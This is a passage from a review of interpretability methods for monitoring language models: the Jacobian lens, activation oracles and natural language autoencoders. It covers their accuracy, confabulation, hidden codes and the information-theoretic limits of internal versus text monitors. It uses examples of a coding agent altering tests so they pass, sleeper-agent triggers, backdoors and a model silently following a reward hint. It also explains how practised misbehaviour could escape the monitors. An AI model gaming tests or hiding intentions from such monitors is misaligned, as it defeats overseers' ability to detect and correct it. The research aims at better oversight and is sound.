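In a harder test, the researchers checked whether many different computations read the same direction, using 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. If "France" is swapped for "China", for example, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the reading. The swap worked least often for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the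 J-space, or because its working representation of them doesn't line up with the tokens for those numbers.

### Does the readable part do the work?

If the J-space accounts for so little of an activation, the rest might contain the same concept in a form the lens can't read, and the model might be using that instead. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each concept without using the lens. They collected prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split each probe into its J-space part, which usually explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder.

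They repeated the swaps on 90 prompts. Swapping only the J-space parts changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the word directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainders did so in 28% of trials, although the remainders made up most of each probe.

To test whether that 28% came from a second route to the answer that the lens doesn't detect, the researchers swapped the remainders again while holding the concept's J-space contents at their original values throughout the network. The success rate fell to 6%. In most of the 28%, later layers had apparently computed the new concept from the remainder and written it back into the J-space, where the model then used it. This helps monitoring, because it means that reasoning of this kind mostly passes through a part of the activation that researchers can read.

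The J-space can also contain a calculation unrelated to the text the model is writing. Anthropic had Claude copy a sentence about a painting while silently calculating 3² − 2. The J-space readings showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". GPT-6 Astra did much the same when it wrote about a desk and a mug while recalling an official's name.

Claude's control over these contents was imperfect. When the researchers told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the readings less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they didn't mention it at all. A concept may therefore still appear in the readings when a model tries not to think about it, at least if the model has no more control than these models did.

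Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-space contents by deleting the ten most active word directions at every token position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and extract facts from a passage about as well as before. When they did this over the widest band of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

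On school mathematics problems, the deletion did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that text can hold intermediate results the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space. If they're right, the J-lens should be most useful on tasks where a model has stopped writing down its steps, which is where a text monitor has the least to read.

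### Computation that bypasses the J-space

Some computations don't depend on the J-space at all, which is the most important limit for monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving Claude several tasks that depend on the same fact. In one experiment, they showed Claude a Spanish passage that never named its language and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read the question. In another, they showed it text with lines of a consistent width, about 46 characters in one case. Claude has to track the line length to continue such a text with line breaks in the right place. This time they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

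| Task | Does the fact appear in the reading? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage in its language | Yes | No, the model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | No, the model still notices it |
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes, from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
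| Continue the text with matching line breaks | No | No, the lines break in the same place |
| State the line length | Yes | Yes, from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes, from F to S |

The pattern was consistent across eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. When Claude continued the Spanish text, the readings contained "Spanish", but changing it made no difference, so the presence of a word doesn't show that the model is using it for the task. The line-length experiment is more worrying for a monitor because the model was clearly using the line length, yet the readings contained no numbers.

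Gurnee and colleagues describe such processing as automatic and accept that a misaligned behaviour could also become automatic if the model had practised it enough. A coding agent that had altered thousands of tests during training might do it again without "cheat" ever appearing in a reading. The sleeper agent's response to a date may be automatic in the same way. Working out how to deceive a particular person in an unfamiliar situation is closer to the multi-step tasks that did depend on the J-space. But the experiments used harmless tasks, so they don't show which kinds of misbehaviour depend on it.

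In the line-length results, number words were absent while the model was only breaking lines but appeared in the reading as soon as a question required the count. An auditor might be able to bring other hidden information into the J-space by asking about it, though a question could also introduce a concept that wasn't there before.

### One token at a time

The J-lens has a direction only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and many important concepts don't. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model could represent "twenty-two" as a single concept with no matching token. Some tokens are also too ambiguous to help much. For example, "reward" could refer to a model exploiting its training signal or to an ordinary prize.

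Nanda and his students found an example of what a richer vocabulary can reveal in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model that has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. When the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line of prose that might have been the start of a poem, tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readings, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". Suppressing the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, and suppressing any direction can damage a model in unrelated ways. Nanda suspects that English-centred models have similar representations that the lens can't find because no single token corresponds to them.

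Gurnee and colleagues have extended the lens to some longer words and phrases, but they acknowledge that it captures only part of the underlying structure. Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In some layers, the next part of the model amplified certain SAE features even more strongly than the J-lens directions. Those features may be closer to the representations the model actually uses.

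### Outside tests and false positives

Nanda reports that his team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the average from only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, instead of Anthropic's 1,000, and Gurnee and colleagues' checks suggest that even ten prompts work almost as well. On an open model with 397 billion parameters, computing a lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. A developer could therefore compute a new lens for each version of a model.

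*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, written by a self-described beginner, reports the opposite result. It compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger. Using more text to compute the average didn't change this.

The test scored each lens on how well it predicted the model's next token and the five after that, which is mostly not what the J-lens is for. A lens that returned "spider" when the next token was "8" would lose points. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly until the last few layers. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as the author acknowledges. The failure to predict the five later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens is supposed to register what a model may say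 later. The method probably doesn't work on very small, old models, which also do little of the unspoken reasoning it was built to find.

The more serious doubt is about false positives. Nanda expects many, both because the lens is only an approximation and because people will misread the words it returns. He also expects the lens to miss important things. He thinks the J-lens is good at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour that an investigator hadn't thought of, but much less good at confirming them. He warns that errors probably matter even more when researchers intervene by swapping or deleting word directions. Deleting a word direction removes only part of the concept and may disturb something unrelated, so a failed swap or deletion is weaker evidence than a successful one.

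In a comment on the review, a reader reported using J-lens readings to detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B was silently following hints. On control cases with nothing to find, the readings scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659), where guessing would score 0.5. The commenter regards this as chance and concludes that the lens does not produce false signs of concealment. But the interval excludes 0.5, so the readings may have contained a little spurious signal.

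On real cases, the J-lens scored 0.746, while a simple classifier that counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the minimum margin the commenter had set in advance, so the J-lens did not clearly outperform the classifier. The test covered one small model with one planted behaviour, but it compared the J-lens directly with a text-based method.

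## How can a model be trained to describe activations in sentences?

The Jacobian lens returns a list of words without specifying how they are related. Suppose the list contains "test", "wrong" and "pass" when the coding agent changes the test's expected answer. The activations may represent that the test is wrong, or that the program is wrong and the goal is to make it pass anyway. A sentence could distinguish between these explanations.

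Researchers train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in sentences. Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached, so researchers have to find something else to train the model on. One solution is to ask only questions whose answers the researchers already know from the text that produced the activation. Another is to let the model write freely and check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

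### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train a language model, called the decoder, to answer questions about an assistant from the assistant's activations. They give the assistant a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation, such as "Talk like a pirate", and record its activations as it chats with a user. A model that can see the system prompt then answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers train the decoder to give the same answers from the question and the activations alone. In some cases the decoder gets activations only from the conversation, not from the system prompt, so it has to infer the instructions from how they affected those later activations.

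*LatentQA* reports that the decoder beat probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and extracting facts about how things are related. The decoder also improved with more training data and larger models.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could answer almost any question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, and it usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

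h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the activation from the model under study, hᵢ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder i, and the double bars mean a vector's length. If hᵢ has length 20 and vᵢ has length 300, the software shrinks vᵢ to length 20 before adding it. The oracle can therefore take activations from any layer without a separate adjustment for each.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. They combined the system-prompt questions with yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the oracle to guess up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate examples from any text. When they compared oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, one trained on 60% guessing examples did better on most tests than one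 trained only on questions. Learning to recover text from activations apparently helps an oracle answer other questions about them.

The most interesting tests used models that had been trained further (fine-tuned) to have knowledge or habits that appear nowhere in the prompt. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models. In one test, 20 models had learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the models followed encoded instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, but prompting the models in the right way worked better than both.

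Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave a model only a person's name and asked the oracle for one of the facts. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for a copy with no oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Weak representation of the facts in the activations may explain part of this gap, because the same models fell to near chance when asked yes-or-no versions of the questions.

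These results show that oracles can generalize well beyond their training, but most of the answers in the hardest tests were wrong. An oracle also doesn't indicate which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues never trained their oracle to express uncertainty, and they saw it answer even when its confidence was low.

An oracle can be a different model from the one whose activations it reads. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single decoder for activations from several different models, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that a small Qwen model could decode activations from larger models better than decoders matched to those models. By contrast, earlier work cited by Karvonen and colleagues found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. This matters for monitoring because a copy of a misaligned model might share its misalignment,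 so an overseer would rather not rely on it for an honest account.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which removes the need for known answers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In an NLA, the compressed form is a passage of English.

An NLA consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ:

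z = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(z)

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor lacks information it needs to rebuild the activation accurately, and the distance grows.

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model under study. Its prompt contains a special token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces the token's usual starting vector with h, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model that stops at the layer h came from. It reads the description, and a learned map converts its last vector into ĥ.

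The reconstructor learns by regression. Each description is paired with the original activation, so the software can calculate how to change each weight to bring ĥ closer to that activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses words, and the calculation can't pass back through that choice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is the negative of its squared error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the one with an error of 0.2 more likely and the one with an error of 0.4 less likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time, so it keeps adapting to the verbalizer's style.

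The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning h̄ gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7.

### The warm start

Starting both models as copies of the target didn't work. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. This can happen because the loss rewards any text the reconstructor can decode, even if people can't read it.

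The researchers fixed this with a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would be using at that point to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history that ended partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Opus wrote that the title needed completing and that the passage was a formal chronicle of court intrigue. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

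The warm start typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models studied, with roughly equal gains each time the number of training steps doubled. A penalty during reinforcement learning kept the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it had learned in the warm start.

An NLA therefore depends more on human and machine guesses than the word "unsupervised" suggests. Opus could see the text but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about another model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

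### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually completed it with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, as earlier work at Anthropic had found for Claude Haiku 3.5 using a different method.

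To test whether this plan affected the poem, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = reconstructor(z edited) − reconstructor(z original)

The difference Δ is a steering vector that points from the rabbit version towards the mouse version. They scaled it and added it to the model's activation at the line break only:

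h(new) = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering. At 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt mouse version changed nothing in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5. For Haiku 3.5, the researchers had trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

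Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment to address the objection that the vector might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of its activations and steered with the difference, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit named no number, so it couldn't have promoted one directly. However, the effect is fragile, and the setup didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

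In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the experiment shows a causal link but question whether it reveals a belief. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers were penalized.

Both experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. A researcher could have written the rabbit and mouse descriptions by hand and steered with the difference between their reconstructions. Successful steering would show that the reconstructor can turn text into an effective activation, but not that the verbalizer's original description was true. The best evidence that the rhyme description was true is that a separate method had already found such a plan in Haiku 3.5.

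### Which claims are true?

The descriptions contain many confabulations, which are claims that are false or have no basis in the activation. In the rhyme example, the verbalizer's output included quoted phrases that were not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text to find out which kinds of claims in its descriptions deserve more trust. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check each one against the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about themes, such as "the passage concerns records of the Joseon dynasty", were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, when a passage was about Korean history, the description might name a specific book on the subject that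 the passage never mentioned.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim from the final token was more likely to be accurate if it had also appeared at earlier tokens. Repetition is a useful guide to accuracy, but neighbouring activations are similar, so the verbalizer could make the same mistake at several of them.

A third clue was that deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did. This can suggest which claims are more likely to be false, but the pattern was too noisy in individual texts to identify them automatically. In practice, Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs.

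More training raised the FVE but left the rate of false claims about the same. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained NLAs on a small Qwen model with less data, and the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

### A good reconstruction can come from a false description

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if it doesn't describe the activation correctly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can lead a reader to the right book while revealing very little about what the book argues.

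*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of corrupting the warm start. In one version, the researchers added a call for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every summary by Claude. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another, Claude made its summaries as false as it could. The NLA trained on these reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 from an ordinary warm start, although only 0.7% of its claims were true.

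Part of the reason for the high FVE is probably that a few accurate words account for most of it. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the usual summaries, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Although the experiment used one small model, and its verbalizers were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, it shows that a high FVE is compatible with descriptions that are almost entirely false.

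*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for the same small Qwen model. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be present. The reconstruction stayed good when the descriptions were paraphrased but collapsed when their content words were masked. The reconstructor seems to rely on the gist of a description and largely ignore its details, so training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to get the details right.

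### Testing for hidden codes

Two models trained together could also develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might begin descriptions of French text with the word "notably", and the reconstructor might learn to treat that word as a sign of French. People reading the description would then interpret it differently from the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions without changing their meaning: they paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. If the information were hidden in particular words or their order, the reconstruction should have become much worse. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Summarizing the descriptions briefly reduced the FVE a lot, but it also removes real information. These results are good evidence against codes that depend on exact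 wording.

A code could also consist of false statements, and paraphrasing might not reveal it. If a verbalizer always wrote "the story mentions a mirror" when the story contained a lamp, a French translation would still mention a mirror, and the reconstructor might still return the activation for a lamp. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models that read stories built from a template, so the correct description of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training.

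Dingeto exposed these codes by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that hadn't trained with the verbalizer. This reconstructor still relied on the true statements but not on the false ones. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs use such codes, but some of their false claims may help the reconstructor, since deleting a false claim related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, the name of the wrong Korean book may have helped the reconstructor recover the general subject.

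### Training for accuracy

Researchers have tried to reduce confabulation by adding a reward for accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each description of a Qwen3-8B activation. The judge was given the text before the activation and several continuations the model might write. It rewarded specific, correct claims and penalized false ones.

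Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. One passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. An ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. A verbalizer trained for accuracy from the start described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that probably took place at a university, which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative. When Bazzani and Mossing added the reward only for a short period at the end of training, false claims became substantially rarer and the descriptions were only slightly vaguer.

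They also found that longer training doesn't always improve the descriptions. Some of the information they wanted, such as how the model had solved a mathematics problem, appeared more often in the descriptions during the first 100 steps and less often after that, while the reconstruction kept improving. A description has limited room, and training probably fills it with whatever information helps the reconstructor most.

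Other projects have used similar incentives. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that most of the names in one Qwen model's descriptions were false, then added a reward for names that appear exactly in the source text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better outputs over worse ones.

All of these methods need something to check the claims against. In Bazzani and Mossing's scheme, the judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, because it can't verify them. Training this way should make a verbalizer more accurate about the text, but it doesn't directly reward accuracy about what the model is thinking.

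Dingeto trained the model under study with a second objective that kept chosen facts easy for a simple probe to read, and then used a probe to check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. In a small language model, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra objective. But a developer has to choose the facts in advance, so the method offers little help with a goal that nobody suspected.

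### Claims about the model's own thinking

The confabulation study has the same limitation. Haiku 4.5 could check claims about the input against the input itself. A claim that the coding agent wants to hide its edit can't be checked this way, because there is no record of what the agent wants. The error rates of 36% to 76% therefore apply only to claims about the input, and the rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown.

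The verbalizer could produce fewer false details when it describes intentions. Dingeto found that a probe recovered specific facts from the Qwen activations about three times less accurately than it recovered the gist, so the verbalizer may produce false details mainly because the activation doesn't contain the true ones. An intention that is shaping the model's next action might be represented more strongly than a name from three paragraphs earlier.

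It could also be higher. In the warm start, the verbalizer learned to write about a model's thoughts from summaries by Opus, which had no access to those thoughts. And because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may draw conclusions that the original model never drew. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues that a user is Irish without drawing that conclusion. An activation oracle could draw it and report that the model believes the user is Irish. Similarly, a verbalizer that detected an altered test and a passing result might infer an intention to cheat, just as a person reading the file changes would. The verbalizer's guess would then look like new evidence about the agent's motive.

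Questions make this problem worse because they suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer into oracles and found that simple changes in wording shifted their scores by about 10 percentage points. One test compared asking why the assistant had given an answer with asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was. These oracles were trained on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might make them more consistent.

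An NLA is given no question, so its claims are unprompted, which makes them stronger evidence. They can also point to possibilities that no one thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

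In that case the NLA supplied a hypothesis and the training data confirmed it. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* argues that NLAs are suited to suggesting hypotheses but shouldn't be the only evidence for a high-stakes conclusion. That seems right while the error rate for their claims about a model's thinking is unknown.

### What the sentences may leave out

A verbalizer can also leave out information. Each Claude NLA reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way up the network in most experiments, and some information may be easier to read at other layers. Bazzani and Mossing tested a standard NLA on Qwen models that had learned to play Taboo. For six of the secret words, it did better with activations from an early layer, even though they had trained it on a later one. A new version trained on 28 layers at once found these words more often.

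If some of the information can't be put into words, reading more layers wouldn't help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility, using the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers call the concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far, though an audit that relied on an NLA might not reveal what the NLA had missed.

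In the line-break experiment, the Jacobian lens failed to show a line length that Claude was using. A verbalizer might find it, because it isn't limited to single words or linear patterns. But it might also write a fluent description of the passage's subject and style that leaves out the line length, and a reader couldn't tell from the description that anything was missing.

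## What would show that activations add information beyond the written reasoning?

A model's activations depend only on its weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the text it has processed so far. A monitor that had both could run the model and compute every activation, so in principle the activations would add nothing to what that monitor could already work out.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states this puzzle formally. Let Y be the fact a monitor wants to know, T the text so far, H the activations at every layer and position, and θ the weights. The mutual information I(Y; H | θ) is the amount by which seeing H reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who knows θ. Then

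I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ)

Given the model's weights, the text and the activations contain the same information. The text and the weights determine the activations, and anyone could recover the text from the activations because they start as vectors looked up in a table of tokens.

Activations can add information beyond the transcript when a monitor doesn't know the model's weights. Suppose a developer has two versions of a coding agent, and only one has learned to make checks pass by whatever means. Both make the same edit and write that they are "fixing the build". The transcripts are identical, so a text monitor has to give them the same score. The activations can still differ because the weights differ. As Denamganaï puts it, activations also carry information about the weights, such as a disposition the model acquired in fine-tuning. A lasting goal is also a property of the weights,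 since only they stay the same from one task to the next.

Developers have the weights of their own models, but nobody can work out a model's goals by inspecting billions of numbers. The practical question is how much information a monitor with limited computing power can extract.

### Information that a monitor can use

Mutual information does not account for limits on computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so they have as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from them.

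Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of predictors, V, which could be all linear classifiers or all language models of a certain size. For a goal G and a transcript C, the remaining uncertainty is

H_V(G | C) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(G) that any predictor in V can reach using C

Here p(G) is the probability the predictor gave to the correct answer. A predictor that gave it 50% has a penalty of 1 bit, and one that gave it 90% has a penalty of 0.15 bits. If R is a reading of the model's internals, which could be raw activations, a probe's score or a verbalizer's description, the usable information it adds to the transcript is

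H_V(G | C) − H_V(G | C, R)

Computation alone can increase usable information, as when someone decrypts a message, but it can't increase mutual information. A verbalizer's description of an activation can't contain more information about a goal than the activation itself, but it can give a person more usable information, because people can use a sentence more easily than a list of 8,000 numbers.

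Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show how to estimate this difference in *Conditional probing*. Researchers train one predictor on the transcript alone and another on the transcript and the reading together, then subtract the first score from the second. It is more common to test the reading by itself and compare its score with the baseline's, but this can be misleading. Hewitt and colleagues studied how language models represent parts of speech. The word alone is usually enough to tell whether it is a noun or a verb, so a representation that encoded only the ambiguous cases would score worse than the word, even though it contained the information the word lacks. In a model called RoBERTa, their method found that information beyond the word's identity persisted into much later layers than the usual comparison had suggested.

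The result depends on V, the set of predictors allowed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can encode a property in a form that linear predictors can't use. Activations may therefore add nothing for a linear probe but a lot for a larger network.

An internal monitor can also appear to add a lot because the text monitor was weak. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide a text monitor's errors into two parts. An information gap means the monitor can't tell from the CoT what the model will do, for example because the reasoning is encoded. An elicitation error means the monitor could predict the model's output but would misjudge it, perhaps because of a plausible excuse. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to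 be the larger part for current models, and developers can reduce them with a larger monitor, more computation or better instructions. If an internal monitor only makes up for elicitation errors, improving the text monitor might have worked just as well.

Anwar and colleagues also show that the information gap disappears when the monitor is the model itself, because the model predicts its own outputs perfectly. A copy of the model is therefore a strong text monitor in principle, if it reports honestly.

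### Two monitors and 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts and knows that a misaligned goal influenced 50 of them. The developer sets a text monitor and an internal monitor to each flag 1% of the 950 harmless transcripts, or about 10. The text monitor flags 30 of the 50 misaligned transcripts, and the internal monitor flags 25.

Suppose a text monitor catches 30 of 50 cases of misaligned goals and an internal monitor catches 25. How much the internal monitor adds depends on which 25 it catches. If the text monitor also caught all of them, the pair catches only 30. If the two monitors' misses are independent, the internal monitor catches half of the 20 cases the text monitor missed, and the pair catches 40. In the best case, it catches all 20, and the pair catches all 50.

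A predictor that knew only that 5% of the transcripts were misaligned would have an average penalty of 0.29 bits. Knowing which transcripts the text monitor had flagged would reduce the penalty to 0.17 bits. If the two monitors' errors were independent, also knowing the internal monitor's flags would reduce it to 0.12 bits, so the internal monitor would add about 0.05 bits of usable information per transcript. If the developer had instead measured each monitor's usable information separately and subtracted the text monitor's from the internal monitor's, the result would have been negative.

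Comparing 40 catches with 30 is still misleading, because the pair also raises more false alarms than the text monitor alone. If the two monitors' false alarms are independent, the pair flags about 19 harmless transcripts, a false-positive rate of 2%. A fairer comparison is with the text monitor alone at a lower threshold, set so that it also flags 2% of harmless transcripts. If it then catches 36, the internal monitor adds 4 catches instead of 10. If it catches 41, the developer would do better to use the text monitor alone at that threshold. A difference of 4 out of 50 could also easily be due to chance, so experiments of this size can detect only large effects.

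An internal monitor can be useful even if it catches no misaligned transcripts that the text monitor misses. If the text monitor catches 30 misaligned transcripts and the internal monitor catches 25 of the same ones, their false alarms may still fall on different transcripts. Nearly all the transcripts that both monitors flag would then be misaligned, so the developer could review those first.

### A rival that sees only the text

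Verbalizers are language models, so an obvious baseline is the same language model given the text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. It defines privileged information as information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting the model.

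They used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and tested two ways of reading their activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training, which then continues a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the training method from *LatentQA*, gives the decoder the activations of every token at one layer. The test questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods. For example, the input might mention a country, and the question would be about its currency. Other questions were about foods, athletes, products and stars. The text-only baseline received the input and the question.

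| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only reader on average. Patchscopes did worst, even though it produced one output per layer of the copy and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any output contained the answer.

A verbalizer could succeed on such questions through text inversion, which means recovering the input from the activations and answering from the recovered text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input from its activations. An ordinary Llama given only the rebuilt text and the question also averaged 64% accuracy. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer does more than text inversion, though this result doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

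Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the same applies to their own evaluations of NLAs, which test whether descriptions recover facts such as a user's gender or occupation. They say a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all of these tasks, so they use the evaluations to compare NLAs with one another, especially during training, and not to show that NLAs are better than other methods. They also point out that an NLA can't reproduce its whole input, because its descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input, and those may be enough to answer a question.

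Denamganaï proves more generally that if the transcript settles a question, no activation or description can contain more information about the answer than the transcript does. An evaluation made up of such questions can measure how much information a tool loses, but it can't show that the tool adds any.

### When the verbalizer supplies the answer

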